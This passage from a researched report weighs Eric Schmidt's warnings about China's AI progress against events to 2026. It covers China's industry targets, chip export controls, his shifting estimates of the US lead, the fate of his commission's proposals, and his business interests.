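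Whether China met the target also depends heavily on what counts as the core industry. The AIDP had a separate 2025 target of 5 trillion yuan for "related industries", and counting 8% of that as core would be enough to meet the smaller target. Still, China would have missed the smaller target only if the official estimate were about 75% too high. China probably met it, but the target was for the size of China's industry, not its position relative to America's.

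### What could happen by 2030?

The 2030 targets are to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre and to build a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Growth of less than 7% a year from the mid-2025 level of 700 billion yuan would be enough to reach that size. *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reports a far larger projection from an institute under China's industry ministry, but that projection covers the "core industries for smart economy". This category seems much wider than the AIDP's core, and the figure is closer to the plan's 2030 target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries.

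Whether China will "dominate the industries of AI", as Schmidt put it, depends on what "dominate" means. If it means earning most of the world's AI revenue, China is far from doing so. A Chinese state academy counted 6,003 AI companies in China and 13,725 in the US as of September 2025 (Tong, 2026, *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says*). Free or very cheap models also bring in little money. It is more realistic that China will become the default supplier of cheap models and robots. That would also suit Beijing's priorities. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries and are not mainly trying to build human-level general intelligence.

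The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models might strengthen China's position by making it easier to put AI into factories, logistics and robots. That use generates real-world experience that American companies would find hard to match, even with better models. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that experience from factories will lead to better AI.

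Bloomberg Intelligence published the most prominent recent forecast on 28 October 2026. It expects China to lead in eight of 17 key industries by the end of 2030, including large language models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the forecast in *彭博行业研究：中国AI大模型将在2030年引领全球* (2026), whose headline says Chinese models will lead the world. But the analysts expect the US and China to lead AI jointly, with neither likely to dominate, and think American models may keep a narrow lead at the frontier. These forecasts are compatible because the analysts see China's strength in low-cost use. They also expect China to become competitive in chips without being self-sufficient. According to a second 凤凰网 article, they warn that China's AI companies will have to wait for profits until the price war eases.

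The security company Recorded Future (2025) was more doubtful in May 2025. It thought China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the US on the timetable Beijing wants, and expected China to be a close second that might be ahead at times or in some sectors. The two forecasts differ on how strong China will be, but neither has it dominating the AI industries in 2030.

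## Which of Schmidt's reasons held up, and how did his own estimate change?

Schmidt was right that China had the engineers to compete, but most of his other reasons explain little of what happened. He also doubted that the US could usefully restrict exports of AI technology, and chips have since become the clearest US advantage. His estimates of the gap between the two countries have varied from almost nothing to three years. Since May 2026 he has put it at about six months, which is close to the measured gap.

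### The reasons he gave in 2017

Schmidt had thin evidence for Chinese skill (coding contests and the turnout at a Go match), but he was right about it. Chinese companies' models are now within months of American ones. JPMorganChase still rates the US ahead on models and compute, but it lists engineering talent first among China's strengths. The US has also drawn on Chinese talent. In a 2021 podcast for the Hoover Institution, Schmidt said that 20–40% of the top graduate students driving the field were international, and often Chinese.

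He was less clear about data. In 2017 he said AI needed enormous amounts of it, and that data and skilled people put a company ahead, but he didn't say China had more. The State Council came closer, listing "massive data resources" among China's unique advantages, in the translation by Creemers and colleagues. Records of what a billion people buy and watch are useful for recommending videos, but much less useful for language models, which learn mainly from text.

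At a Harvard event in October 2023, Schmidt gave a shortage of Chinese-language data as one reason China was behind. *Former CEO and Chairman of Google Eric Schmidt Talks AI* (Martinez, 2023) reports that he also said developers could generate the data they needed, and that the real problem was talent and algorithms. If so, having more or less data made little difference. He also blamed China's unfamiliarity with open source, but within two years Chinese companies led the world in open-weight models.

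China's national strategy probably mattered less than he suggested. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, an Oxford University study, Ding (2018) argued that the AIDP formalised work that companies and local governments, all pursuing their own interests, had already begun. Schmidt's own company had helped prompt the strategy he was warning about. Two professors who advised on the plan told a reporter that the 2016 victory of the company's AlphaGo program over the Korean champion Lee Sedol had been a "Sputnik moment".

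The US government published an AI Action Plan in July 2025, 34 days before China's State Council released another major plan, according to ChinaTalk. American companies had stayed ahead for the previous eight years without a national plan as thorough. China's state funding is a better argument for its planning than the planning documents are. American Affairs reports that the Chinese state aggressively organises and subsidises AI infrastructure. Schmidt also named subsidies and plentiful electricity as Chinese advantages at Harvard in November 2024, as Mao and Patel report in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*.

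His complaints about research and immigration were reasonable, but neither problem had ended the US lead by 2025. Congress rejected most of the research cuts that President Trump proposed in 2017. Schmidt still complained in 2021 that research spending, at 0.7%, was at its lowest since Sputnik. He must have meant federal spending as a share of the economy, because companies spend far more. R&D World reports that American companies outspent Chinese ones on research and development by nearly 2.5 to 1 in 2024, though China was about to pass the US in total spending adjusted for prices. The US did not take his advice on immigration. In June 2025 it again barred most Iranians, whom he had used as his example. The damage from turning away young researchers may take longer than eight years to show.

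### Chips and export controls

In 2017 Scharre asked whether the US should keep some parts of AI technology from other countries. Schmidt doubted this would work, because so many people understood the mathematics and there was no "fissile material" to restrict. He was comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which nobody can build without enriched uranium or plutonium, however well they know the physics.

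Schmidt was right about the mathematics and wrong about the hardware. The State Council plan he had read already listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses. Four months after his talk, Ding estimated each country's share of the world total for four drivers of AI (hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial sector) and combined the shares into a score out of 100. The US scored 33 and China 17.

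China trailed in hardware and every other driver except data. The two countries would have tied only if data had counted more than four times as much as each of the other drivers. Ding called the index a first cut, and some of its measures were crude. But Ding's comment to Axios that talent and hardware were the main American advantages, reported in *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018), was a better guide to the next few years than Schmidt's list.

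Schmidt changed his mind while chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. In July 2020, he said in Brookings' *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era* that the commission was coming to think hardware was more worth protecting than software, though controls could not replace innovation. By March 2021, he wanted the US to stay two chip generations ahead of China. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

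The gap in compute is now very large. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The ratio between these two sites may differ from the ratio between the two countries as a whole.

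The gap in investment looks even wider. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China, according to CIW. These figures omit what established companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own revenue. They also omit Chinese guidance funds, which local governments and state-owned companies set up to invest in favoured industries. But it seems very unlikely that those funds put more than $270 billion into AI in a single year, which is what closing the gap would have required.

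People disagree about whether the export controls preserved the American lead. Futurism's *AI With Chinese Characteristics* attributes much of China's lag to Western restrictions, and in 2023 Schmidt listed the lack of advanced chips among China's problems. But Caixin Global (2025) says the controls spurred the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon to develop their own chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise says that constraints on the industry are pushing Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress.

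Schmidt has moved towards the second view. In November 2024 he said limiting hardware "worked for a while". In May 2026, according to a rough transcript (sozai.app's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*), he said he had strongly favoured the policy but it was "largely beginning to not work". He added that Chinese models had come close to the best American ones using Huawei's slower Ascend chips, with clever software making up for the hardware.

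Both views could be right, since a shortage of chips can make developers more efficient and still leave them behind. What matters is how far China would have got without the controls, and nobody can observe that. Some of the usual evidence is weaker than it looks, though:

- Chinese models were already well behind in late 2022, before the controls could have had much effect, so the controls did not create the American lead.
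- DeepSeek's success is poor evidence that the controls failed. The company trained the model underlying R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the 2022 rules, which the US didn't restrict until a year later.
- The controls can't take all the credit for China's chip industry either. Ding described the government funding "national champions" in chips in 2018.
- Chinese companies publish many of their efficiency methods, so American companies can use the same methods with far more compute.

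On balance, the controls probably helped the US stay ahead, because hardware is China's weakest area. No one can say how many months they added to the US lead.

### His later estimates

Schmidt has given many estimates since 2017, and they don't form a steady trend.

| Date | Schmidt's estimate |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | US ahead; possibly level in five years |
| January 2020 | China could overtake in five to ten years |
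| July 2020 | China already leads in "key categories" |
| Spring 2021 | US ahead; China catches up in "a few years, not five years" |
| October 2023 | China "a couple of years" behind |
| May 2024 | US two to three years ahead |
| November 2024 | China level or very close |
| Spring 2025, as he recalled it in 2026 | China one to two years behind |
| May 2026 | China within six months |
| October 2026 | China about six months behind |

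Schmidt gave the 2021 estimate in CBS News' *Tech giant Eric Schmidt warns China is catching up*, calling it his personal opinion because the commission had given no date. In September 2022, less than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a group he chaired sounded gloomier. It warned that the US was unlikely to close "the growing technology gaps with China" without targeted action, according to Ignatius in *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?*.

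Schmidt seems to have changed his mind because of ChatGPT. At a Harvard event in October 2023, he said that China was "late to the party", though he still thought it could pass the US (Cunningham, 2023, *Eric Schmidt on Benefits, Challenges of AI*). Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* reports that he raised his estimate of the US lead in May 2024. That estimate was too long, because a Chinese model passed GPT-4 that same month, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

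Schmidt's November 2024 estimate is the one news reports have most likely distorted. Mao and Patel, who covered his Harvard talk for the student newspaper, wrote that he thought the US was falling behind, but they quote him saying only that China had found enough chips "to pull it off". Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024) dates the talk to 18 November, when he was promoting a new book. In a Bloomberg interview about a new book, probably from the same weeks, he said he had believed China was two to two and a half years behind and had been wrong. Two new Chinese models had persuaded him that "they've caught up or they're very close behind", according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. This is clearer than anything in the Harvard report, and it does not put China ahead. In January 2025 he called DeepSeek's rise a "turning point".

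Schmidt gave the six-month estimate in May, at an exposition held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank. SCSP's *The Countdown is On* schedules the forum for 7–8 May, and SCSP (2026) posted the video on 13 May. IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) reported the estimate on 25 June, after the video spread on Chinese social media. A Ukrainian report from 1 July also has China half a year behind, but it covers a different talk, which GCEPS (2026), a Princeton economics centre, dates to 22 May. So he did not revise his estimate over the summer. He was still saying about six months on 22 October, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月* (2026).

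In the May talk, Schmidt said the gap had narrowed from one or two years to six months within a year. That leaves out November 2024, when he thought China was almost level. The lag that Epoch AI measured changed much less between 2023 and 2025 than his opinion did, and he appears to have reacted strongly to whichever models had just come out. But he ended up agreeing with the measurements that the US was ahead in 2025. *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2025), published that December, still discussed how the US could remain the global leader.

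He now worries more about how widely AI is used. In October 2026 he credited China with cheaper models and faster deployment, and predicted that most countries would use Chinese AI. By contrast, Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, had argued to a Senate committee that China was much worse at spreading new technology through its own economy than at inventing it.

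### Did the warning change the outcome?

A warning can fail to come true because people act on it. Schmidt had a good chance to bring this about, since his commission gave Congress more than 700 pages of advice in March 2021, including draft laws. These were some of the main proposals he described at the time, and what became of them:

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Limit China's access to advanced chip technology | Export controls in October 2022, tightened in 2023 |
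| Spend $30–40 billion on American chip-making | $39 billion for factories in the CHIPS Act of 2022 |
| Build a national computing network for AI researchers | A pilot from January 2024 |
| Roughly double research funding every year or so for several years | Not adopted |
| Found an academy to train technologists for the civil service | Not adopted |
| Create a technology council under the vice president | Not adopted |
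| Make it easier for top foreign researchers to stay | No major new law |

The chip factories came too late to matter in 2025, when American AI companies still got nearly all their advanced chips from Taiwan. Of the proposals that were adopted, only the export controls could have made a substantial difference by then. Schmidt said in 2026 that he had worked hard on hardware controls with the first Trump administration and the Biden administration, but that is his own account, and officials had other reasons to act.

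Private companies did more than the government to keep the US ahead. Google researchers published the transformer before Schmidt gave his 2017 talk, and OpenAI published GPT-3 ten months before the commission's final report. Heavy private investment in recent years paid for the compute. The government deserves some credit for funding the universities that trained these researchers, but it had been doing that for decades. The US stayed ahead despite ignoring much of Schmidt's advice, so it is hard to argue that his warning saved the American lead. He also seems to have overstated how much that lead depended on the government following his advice.

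### His business interests

Some critics object that Schmidt stands to profit from the race he warns about. In October 2022 CNBC reported that he and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. CNBC found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. He gave his May 2026 estimate at an event held by SCSP, a think tank that he co-founded and chairs and of which he is the main funder, according to Fortune (2025). In that talk he said he had a company in Ukraine and had started a data-centre business.

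The conflict is clearest with electricity. The Ukrainian news site ZN.UA reports that Schmidt told Congress the American technology industry would need another 90–100 gigawatts by 2030. He now has a business that would benefit if the government helped provide that power.

Schmidt briefly discussed conflicts of interest in 2017, saying that he couldn't promote Alphabet's products inside the military and never would. That doesn't address the broader worry about what he persuades the government to fear and pay for. A better defence is that he hasn't always been alarmist, since in 2023 and 2024 he said the US was years ahead. But in May 2024 he also warned that premature regulation could hurt American competitiveness, so he has made arguments that suit technology companies whether the US lead is long or short.

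Schmidt's interests are a good reason to check his estimates against other people's. His current estimate holds up well. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, also put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).
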